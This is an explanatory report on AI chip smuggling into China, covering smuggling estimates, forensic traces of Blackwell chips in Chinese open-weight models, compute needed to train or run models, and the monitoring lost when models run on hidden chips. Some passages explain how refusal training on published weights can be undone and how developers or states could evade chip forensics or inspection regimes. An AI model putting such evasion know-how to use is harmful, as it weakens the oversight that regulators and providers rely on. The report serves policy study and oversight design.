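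Analysts can try the same comparison for a whole country using trade statistics. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* mentions another Epoch analysis, from September 2026, which found trade figures consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of advanced chips through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. At the price per chip in the Super Micro case, that would be very roughly 95,000 chips. "Consistent with" is a weak claim, because trade statistics record the value of goods that crossed a border but not who ended up using them.

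### Epoch AI's list of known cases

Epoch's April 2026 study estimates how much AI computing power smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It starts from 12 alleged cases in indictments and press investigations, omitting attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, which Epoch rounds to "nearly 300,000".

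Two of the 12 cases make up about nine-tenths of that total. Epoch puts the Super Micro case at 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed gap at 111,000. The other ten range from six chips, sold by a college student, to about 10,000. The two large cases account for a larger share of the total in H100e than in chip count because Epoch assumes that many of the processors were B200s, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. Its figures imply that one B200 equals about 2.5 H100e and an older A100 less than a third of an H100e.

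Neither large case is proven. Prosecutors have described a scheme in the Super Micro case, but the Megaspeed figure consists entirely of chips that Nvidia did not find. If all 50,000 of those chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse, Epoch's total would fall from 282,000 to about 170,000 H100e. Epoch therefore treats its estimate as neither a minimum nor a maximum.

### From known cases to a total

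Epoch then adjusts for the chance that some allegations are false or exaggerated. It assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall and adds further uncertainty for individual cases. For Super Micro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it allows for the possibility that none of the hardware did.

It then corrects for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about 25% of diverted computing power is publicly known, so for every chip in a known case there are three others. The main text gives a 90% range of 10 to 80% for this detection rate, although one of the study's notes gives 10 to 60%. There is no direct evidence for any of these numbers. Epoch drew on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than many other illicit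 trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace the earlier shipments. But tax authorities receive annual returns that they can audit, and BIS had nothing similar for most chips abroad until November 2026, which would suggest a lower rate.

The detection rate affects the result more than anything else. Suppose 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China (a round number for illustration, not Epoch's). If that was 60% of all smuggling, the total would be 250,000. At 25% it would be 600,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million. Changing this one assumption produces almost all of Epoch's final range.

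Epoch combines the uncertainties using a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of totals. Working from the diversion cases, Epoch gets a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The interval reflects Epoch's confidence given its assumptions, unlike an opinion poll's margin of error, which comes from random sampling.

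Epoch makes a second estimate from sales within China. Selling these chips is legal there, so sellers advertise and some talk to reporters. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch multiplies the estimated number of sellers (38 to 150 for 2024, and 20 to 200 for 2025) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000). It raises the upper limit to 40,000 a year for April to July 2025, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. During those months one seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. Epoch then scales up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find.

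This gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The number of chips per seller is the largest source of uncertainty, because the top of its range is nearly 60 times the bottom and a few very large dealers could hold more chips than all the others combined. Much of the evidence also comes from what sellers told journalists, and dealers looking for customers have a reason to exaggerate their stock.

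Epoch then averages random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the resale figure, even though that figure has the smaller weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging the draws raises the median.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch's list of resales, and both lists draw heavily on a few newspaper investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

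Epoch puts the known cases at about a quarter of the computing power China had acquired legally or produced itself, which implies that China had about 1.2 million H100e from those sources. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips brings China's total to nearly 1.9 million, of which about a third was smuggled. The smuggled share would be about a fifth at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top. The median is also about 3% of the world's AI computing power and close to what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the time.

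### Earlier estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already studied this question twice. In late 2023, according to Epoch, CNAS thought smuggling was still fairly small but expected larger operations to follow. By June 2025, it believed that larger operations had begun. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

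That estimate also comes from a simulation, which models two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large quantities from server makers and re-export some of them. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which would imply around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers could have been advertising the same chips. If the median is right, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, though CNAS gives a range of 1 to 40%.

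Next to each other, CNAS's 140,000 and Epoch's 660,000 look like a nearly fivefold increase in less than a year. But CNAS counted chips for one year, while Epoch measured H100e over two. Epoch's study includes a comparison that puts the estimates into the same units:

| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Chips | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
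| CNAS | 2024 | H100e | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | H100e | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Chips | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | H100e | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Chips | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | H100e | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

For 2024, the two estimates differ by only about 33,000 chips. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch assumes that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67%, with older A100s making up the rest. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their total computing power tripled as smugglers switched to Blackwells.

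The estimates are not fully independent, so their similarity is weaker evidence that they are right. Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS, and Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who built the CNAS model, gave feedback on Epoch's study. A third estimate, of 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, comes from Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who projected CNAS's figure for 2024 forward.

Press reports have often confused the units. The Blaze gives Epoch's interval as a number of Nvidia processors. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* attributes to Epoch an estimate of about two million chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, but the April study's estimate is 466,000, and the top of its interval is about 1.1 million.

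### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia has disputed some of the evidence behind such estimates. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwells. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, unnamed sources said that Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested the servers in Southeast Asian data centres. Dealers then allegedly took the machines apart, moved them through customs under false descriptions and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of such "phantom" data centres, and called the claims "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*). Fernholz reports that Nvidia and its chief executive also vouched for Megaspeed's data centres, saying that Nvidia staff had visited them.

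Later events have made any general denial of diversion untenable. According to Epoch, Alan Hao Hsu's plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China, and Gregory Meeks says Jensen Huang has now acknowledged some diversion of American chips. The Super Micro indictment also describes auditors inspecting replicas after the real servers had gone, a trick similar to the one Nvidia found far-fetched. Nvidia's narrower statement about DeepSeek may still have been true at the time. No court has examined The Information's account, and the Super Micro indictment doesn't show that DeepSeek received anything.

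Visits by Nvidia staff are also less reassuring than they sound. A visitor can confirm that a data centre exists and is running without establishing that every chip its owner bought is inside. At Megaspeed, Nvidia's own catalogue gave no location for 50,000 chips. In another of Epoch's cases, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker, and Nvidia required an on-site inspection because the order was so large. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

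### Traces in published models

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small group called Unemployment Labs, published a new kind of evidence, an analysis of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). He reported traces of Blackwell chips in six recent models from four Chinese developers: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax's M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash.

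The method relies on how a model's weights are set before training begins. Software fills them with numbers that look random but are determined by a starting value, called a seed. The chip divides this job among parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's H100 generation, called Hopper, has 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which one worker's numbers go to positions 1, 49 and 97 in the list of weights if 48 workers share the job, but to positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 workers do.

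Training changes most of these numbers, but a few survive, such as the weights for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the best matches on weights he had kept out of the search. He calculated that chance alone would produce a best match about 8 standard deviations from the average, while the results for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations from it.

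He also ran the software on physical chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for DeepSeek's older V3 model, where the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian report on the work. The reversal is reassuring because a method biased towards finding Blackwells would have found them in V3 too. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

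DePue identified one alternative explanation. The MI300X, made by Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, has 304 processing units and produces the same layout if all but 148 or 152 of them are switched off. He ruled this out for V4-Flash because the two companies' chips round some numbers differently. Of the 377 surviving values that would differ between the two, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models, since a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster this way for no obvious reason.

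Outside checks of DePue's results were still limited in mid-November. He says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he has not named them. The Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, from Soha, cites an analysis which found that DePue's public code lacked the data for V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro. The analysis also found that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from the four developers in the coverage it reviewed.

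If DePue is right, he has shown which kind of chip created the models' starting values. On X he claimed more, announcing "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwells. But in his report he concedes that the traces support this conclusion "without proving" it, because a developer can create the starting values on one machine and train on others. He adds that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke export law.

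The chips may well have been outside China. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand. Renting chips abroad was apparently legal when these developers trained their models, unless BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule is correct. The November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals only about 300 B200s at Epoch's conversion rate.

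DePue estimates that training the six models took about 12,000 Blackwells, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. He counts five training runs, because K3.1-Pro is a further-trained version of K3. The estimate assumes that each model was trained on the same chips that created its starting values, and his group says it is not confident in the figures. For V4-Flash alone, his range is 250 to 4,500 chips. The Blaze presents the finding as support for Epoch's estimate, but 12,000 Blackwells equal about 30,000 H100e, less than 5% of Epoch's median. Even if all of them had been smuggled, the total could still be near either end of Epoch's interval.

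The absence of a Blackwell trace proves little. The newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies carry traces of Hopper chips, but the method cannot distinguish the H100 from the H800, a version that Nvidia designed for sale in China. He found no trace at all in DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that an American official said in February that the government expected DeepSeek to remove signs of American chips from its next model. DeepSeek may have done so in V4.1-Flash, or may have used different software. Now that the method is public, any developer can defeat it by creating the starting values in another way.

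### What nobody has estimated

Epoch's figures stop at the end of 2025, and no comparable estimate exists for 2026. Licensed sales of H200s may have reduced demand for smuggled ones, and the arrests broke up several large operations. But Chinese buyers still cannot legally get Blackwells, and prosecutors in Taiwan have charged people with smuggling B300s. China's legal supply has also become harder to measure. Fernholz mentions reports that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, so Washington may have approved far more chips than are in use.

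Epoch and CNAS studied only China, so neither gives a figure for Russia, Iran or any other country under American controls. Both estimates would also leave out a chip that disappeared from a data centre in Malaysia but stayed in the country, even though BIS would have lost track of it too.

The estimates also don't show how the chips are grouped. A total of 660,000 H100e could be a few dozen large clusters or thousands of small ones. Sellers' accounts to reporters suggest many small purchases. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, another described a single order of 2,000, and many had only dozens to sell each month. The largest diversion cases may have supplied bigger sites. The official who spoke to Reuters said DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, but gave no public evidence.

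Even less is known about how these chips are used. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models in May 2026 and found that developers seldom disclose what hardware they trained on. DePue's method can supply some of this missing information for open-weight models, but it cannot detect a smuggled chip that only runs finished models or one that a company uses to train a model it never publishes.

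## What hidden chips could train, adapt and run

Outsiders can rarely see what hidden chips are doing, but they can calculate the limits of what the chips could do. The holder could train a new model from scratch, train an existing model further, or run copies of a finished one. Training from scratch needs by far the most computing power and works best with all the chips in one building, while each running copy needs only a server or two.

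### How many chips a training run takes

The size of the run that a set of chips can complete is:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so 40% of peak speed is a fair assumption for a well-run cluster. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second, so at 40% it would complete 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The roughly 750 H100s at the November rule's threshold would complete about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

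Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a run of about that size, on computing time donated by the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), in this case 23 billion of 535 billion. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, run the model, and about four more calculate how the weights should change. With 18 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 800 H100s running at 40% of peak could do that much computation in 90 days, the time between the announcement and 1 December, when Open Athena expected the main phase to end.

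The table applies the same calculation to well-known models, using compute estimates from Epoch AI. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number. The compute and chip figures are rounded.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,500 | 126 |
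| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9,800 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 23,000 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | 148 |

Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The table also covers only the final training run, and developers use a good deal more computing power on experiments and failed attempts. But training with 8-bit numbers can cut the number of chips needed by up to half.

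A holder with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. The 750 H100s would need more than two years to match GPT-4's training compute and more than fifty years to match Grok 4's.

At Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e, smuggled chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, four times the figure for Grok 4. But every chip would have to work on the same training run, and the chips appear to belong to many buyers, some of whom compete. An order of 300 H100s, like those one dealer described, could perform about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, roughly what Meta used to train LLaMA 2 70B in 2023. Among the known allegations, only the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases involve enough hardware for a run close to Grok 4's size, and only if a single user received most of it, which nobody has established.

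Large training runs are also hard to keep going. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Most came from faults in the chips or their memory. Meta could swap in spare machines and restart from a saved copy. A company with smuggled servers can do the same if it has spares, but it would struggle to return broken servers to Nvidia.

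### Adapting an existing model

Someone who starts with a finished model avoids nearly all of this computation. They may download the weights from a public website or, in principle, steal them. For example, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, then on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code and mathematics so that it would follow instructions. The second stage used about 1.3% as many tokens as the first.

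The second stage took about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the six-times rule. The 27 servers in the Lui indictment could do that in less than a day. A single server with eight H100s would need a little over three weeks based on compute alone, but its memory would be too small for the usual method, which stores several extra numbers for each weight while training. Methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need less memory and avoid this problem.

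Developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempts more likely. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that writing the attempts takes more chip time than updating the weights, and that separate machines can write them using a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, used more than 800 machines or groups of machines this way to improve an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. The machines writing attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. Scattered chips are therefore much better suited to this kind of training than to training a model from scratch.

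Some improvements need no training. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation (Kembery, 2024), cites a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that better prompting and similar techniques improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models, so anyone else would probably gain less by applying them now.

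An adapted model's abilities depend mostly on the model it started from, and the freely available models are good. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

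The lag varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a benchmark of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A single average could also understate the gap in practical work if developers of open-weight models train with published tests in mind. Even so, a group with a few smuggled servers could download a model that would have been among the best in the world less than a year earlier. The group would have little reason to train a worse one from scratch unless it wanted to control what went into the model or expected companies to stop publishing theirs.

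Stealing a closed model would remove even that lag. The thief would need enough chips to run the model, and somewhat more to train it further, but not the cluster that produced it.

### Running many copies

Running a model takes about two FLOP per active weight for each token, a third of what training takes. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from July 2025, scores 146 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data, close to Grok 4. It has 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active for any one token, so each token takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 could process about 9,000 tokens a second, and a server with eight could process about 72,000.

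A real server would write text much more slowly than that, because of memory limits that the calculation leaves out. At one byte per weight, the model fills 235 gigabytes, so the weights alone need at least three H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. The chips also have to read the weights from memory again for each new token. At an H100's memory speed of about 3.35 terabytes a second, an eight-chip server needs roughly nine milliseconds to read the whole model. To reach 72,000 tokens a second, it would have to serve more than 600 conversations at once, so that each reading of the weights produced a token for all of them. Each conversation also needs memory for its text so far, and 600 of them would have to share the remaining 400 gigabytes, which long documents would soon fill.

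If each server achieves a tenth of the arithmetic figure, which is a cautious guess, Lui's 27 servers would generate about 190,000 tokens a second. That is enough to run nearly 4,000 copies of the model at once, each writing 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone types. Models that reason at length may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the copies would finish fewer tasks than this speed suggests.

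Servers running a model need not be near each other, since each can hold a complete copy and answer its own requests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a safeguard in which inspectors would restrict how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The link could still carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger exchanges needed to train a model across several groups. For the same reason, smuggled chips spread over thousands of sites are nearly useless for a single frontier training run, but most of them could still run models.

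### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time as researchers find better model designs, cleaner training data and more efficient training methods. This is called algorithmic progress, and it is separate from improvements in chips.

Kembery cites two measurements of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 13 months. At the central estimate, the compute required falls by a factor of about 140 over five years. The factor is 25 at the slow end of the interval and about 2,600 at the fast end.

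The central estimate implies that by December 2026, 45 months after GPT-4's release, a developer could match GPT-4 with about 160 H100s running for 90 days. The interval runs from about 20 chips to about 600. These figures assume that progress continued at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, which is uncertain.

The table of models offers a more recent check. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 after five months with about an eleventh of the compute, and scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with less than an eightieth. These ratios are too large and too uneven to be rates of algorithmic progress. The compute figures for the American models are partly guesses, and their developers may have used more than they needed. A company that follows a few months later can also learn from the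 leader's published work, or train on the answers of the leader's model. Still, the comparison shows that by 2025 about 1,300 H100s, a fifth of the number for GPT-4, were enough to train a far better model.

Not every developer achieves such savings. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which roughly 155 H100s could produce in 90 days. That is very close to the 160 H100s that the central estimate implies for a GPT-4-level model. Yet Lidin and colleagues report that its results were similar to those of LLaMA 2 70B, a 2023 model that used less than twice as much compute and was well below GPT-4. Training over the internet may have reduced Covenant-72B's quality, but Lidin and colleagues attribute its weaker results mainly to data and training methods. Having the chips does not give a group the best methods, so the figure of 160 H100s is probably too low for most groups with hidden chips.

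Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used at the frontier has recently grown about fivefold a year. Developers have used efficiency gains to build better models rather than to save money.

The November rule sets its limit in TPP, which accounts for faster hardware but not for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every 8.4 months, then by late 2029 a cluster of 750 H100s will be able to do what about 15,000 could do when the rule took effect. The 95% interval for that equivalent is 5,000 to 83,000 H100s.

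A regulator would have to lower the threshold continually to keep a particular capability out of reach, but raise it to single out only the largest developers, because their clusters keep growing. Kembery notes that supporters of thresholds expect governments to adjust them over time, but that it is unclear what evidence or procedure a government would use.

### Training across several sites

A developer who cannot put enough chips in one building can try to train a single model across several. The obstacle is communication between the buildings. In the usual method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through its own share of the data and calculates a correction for every weight. The groups must then combine their corrections before any of them can take the next step.

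According to Avraham and colleagues, chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server, and tens of gigabytes a second between servers in the same data centre. Over the internet the rate is usually hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousand times slower than between servers. Epoch AI calculates that one exchange of corrections for DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days over a typical home connection. Training would require about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

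Researchers have reduced the problem in several ways. Each site can take many training steps before it exchanges anything; in one experiment that Epoch AI describes, 500 steps between exchanges reduced performance only slightly. Sites can also send only the largest corrections, at low precision, and keep the rest for later rounds. Machines with little memory can take part if each site holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next.

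These methods lose some efficiency, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight had about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates, admittedly naively, that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result.

Covenant-72B used the first two methods. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, about 17 on average, each with at least eight B200s. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging corrections compressed more than 146-fold, over connections no faster than a good office line. The chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest collaborative run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, disputes this in a press release that claims it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. The larger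 model did not necessarily take more compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. The company has since begun to retrain the model in public.

*Agora*, published by Avraham and colleagues in July 2026, describes a training run on much weaker hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards on internet connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, and the system was 63% as efficient as a central cluster of H100s. The run took only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP by the six-times rule, but it makes training a model in a warehouse of gaming cards, which export rules largely don't cover, slightly more plausible.

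All of this is far from the frontier. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest training runs over the internet at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. Such runs had been growing about 20 times a year, compared with five times for frontier models, so they would catch up in five or six years if both rates continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade because, although it thinks larger runs are technically feasible, it expects the projects to struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That would match the training compute of GPT-4, which is no longer close to the frontier.

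Volunteer projects are a poor guide to what a government or large company could do with hidden chips, though, because it could use identical machines and private fibre-optic cables and would not need to persuade strangers to join. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large companies that link their own distant clusters, which they may well do openly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, although Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

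Scher and Thiergart think that under a treaty banning large training runs, inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because a state that wanted to cheat would have a reason to accept the inefficiency of spreading the work over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. At 40% of peak, one such site would complete about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Matching Grok 4's training compute in that time would take more than 30 sites, even if spreading the work caused no loss of efficiency. That seems technically possible for a state, but each site would need its own power supply and staff, any of which could reveal the project.

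### Whether large clusters still matter

Kembery argues that much of AI governance assumes a world of "Big Compute", in which dangerous models come from a few companies with enormous clusters. Such a world is convenient for regulators because there are few developers to watch, the size of a training run gives early warning of what a model might do, and officials can count the chips. He thinks a second world, "Proliferation", is emerging alongside it, in which people use smaller models, improve old ones cheaply, train on scattered machines and download published weights. In that world, officials see less, have more people to regulate and cannot recall a model once its weights are public.

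His argument has held up fairly well. In 2024 he conceded that decentralised networks were tiny, citing one that offered 85 A100s. Covenant-72B later used an average of about 135 B200s, which together have more than ten times the computing power. Compute thresholds also now miss a great deal. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Grok 4 is the only one of the six models in the table above that threshold, and GPT-5 is below it.

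Kembery also cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. By 2029, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would then cost no more than a family car. This fall is faster than the central estimate for algorithmic progress alone, and it depends on chips also becoming cheaper. He warns that small models may reach a limit that nobody can yet identify, and that the timing is uncertain.

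The main reply is that the most capable models still come from large clusters, and no volunteer network or collection of smuggled servers has produced anything close to them. Many impressive small models also depend on large ones, because their developers train them on text generated by larger models. If the large clusters stopped, progress in small models would probably slow too. Epoch AI expects training over the internet to stay behind the frontier, but says it still limits what governments can control by watching large data centres.

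Algorithmic progress also helps the owners of large clusters. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, someone with 750 hidden H100s can do about 2.7 times as much with them as a year earlier. A frontier developer gets the same improvement and, if recent growth continues, also increases its compute fivefold each year. The holder of the hidden chips would therefore pass GPT-4's level, and later that of today's best models, while falling further behind the newest ones. How worrying that is depends on whether the danger comes from reaching a certain level of capability or from keeping pace with the leaders.

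## Which dangers hidden compute could create

Hidden chips make AI more dangerous only if they let people do something they otherwise could not, or act without being noticed by someone who would have stepped in. An army, a criminal group or a careless developer may also be able to buy chips lawfully, rent them, or pay for a commercial AI service.

In its first study of chip smuggling, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), CNAS worried most about future models that could do scientific research that could contribute to biological or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Developing a frontier model took thousands of chips, so CNAS wanted to keep smuggling down to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. Open-weight models have also changed the problem, because someone with one or two servers can now download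 a capable model and run it privately.

### What monitoring supplies

When people use a commercial AI service, the model runs on chips the provider controls. The provider can see every request, keep records and search them for signs of misuse. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and a separate program called a classifier can block others that the model would have answered. If someone gets around these safeguards, the provider can repair them, ban the customer or withdraw the model.

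The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, set out in July 2026 how much of this disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer can no longer watch or ban every user, anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training to refuse, and nobody can recall the copies. These losses occur on any private computer, including one with a lawful and well-known owner. Hiding the chips removes some further protections:

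| | Commercial service | Private model on lawful chips | Private model on hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | The provider keeps them | The owner may keep them, and a court may be able to demand them | The holder may keep them, but no authority knows whom to ask |
| Refusals | The provider can enforce and update them | The owner can remove them | The holder can remove them |
| Safety tests | Outsiders can test the model | Outsiders can test the published version, but not the owner's changes | The same, and outsiders may not know that a secretly trained model exists |
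| Incident reports | The provider can investigate and publish | The owner decides, unless the law requires a report | The holder would expose itself by reporting |
| Shutdown | The provider can close the account | Police can go to a known address | Police must first find the site |

Most of the loss therefore comes from running a model privately. If the chips are also hidden, courts don't know which owner to question and officials don't know which building to enter.

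Rented chips fall in between. The operator of a data centre does not normally look at what its customers compute, but it knows who pays and can switch the machines off. The November rule strengthens the checks on who pays. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter shipping without a licence must tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. An authority can learn a customer's name from such checks, but not whether the customer is training a translation model or attacking a power company.

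### Military, surveillance and weapons work

The first danger is that a state uses diverted chips to strengthen its armed forces or watch its population. Most of the public evidence concerns China and comes from procurement records, which Chinese universities and military units often publish.

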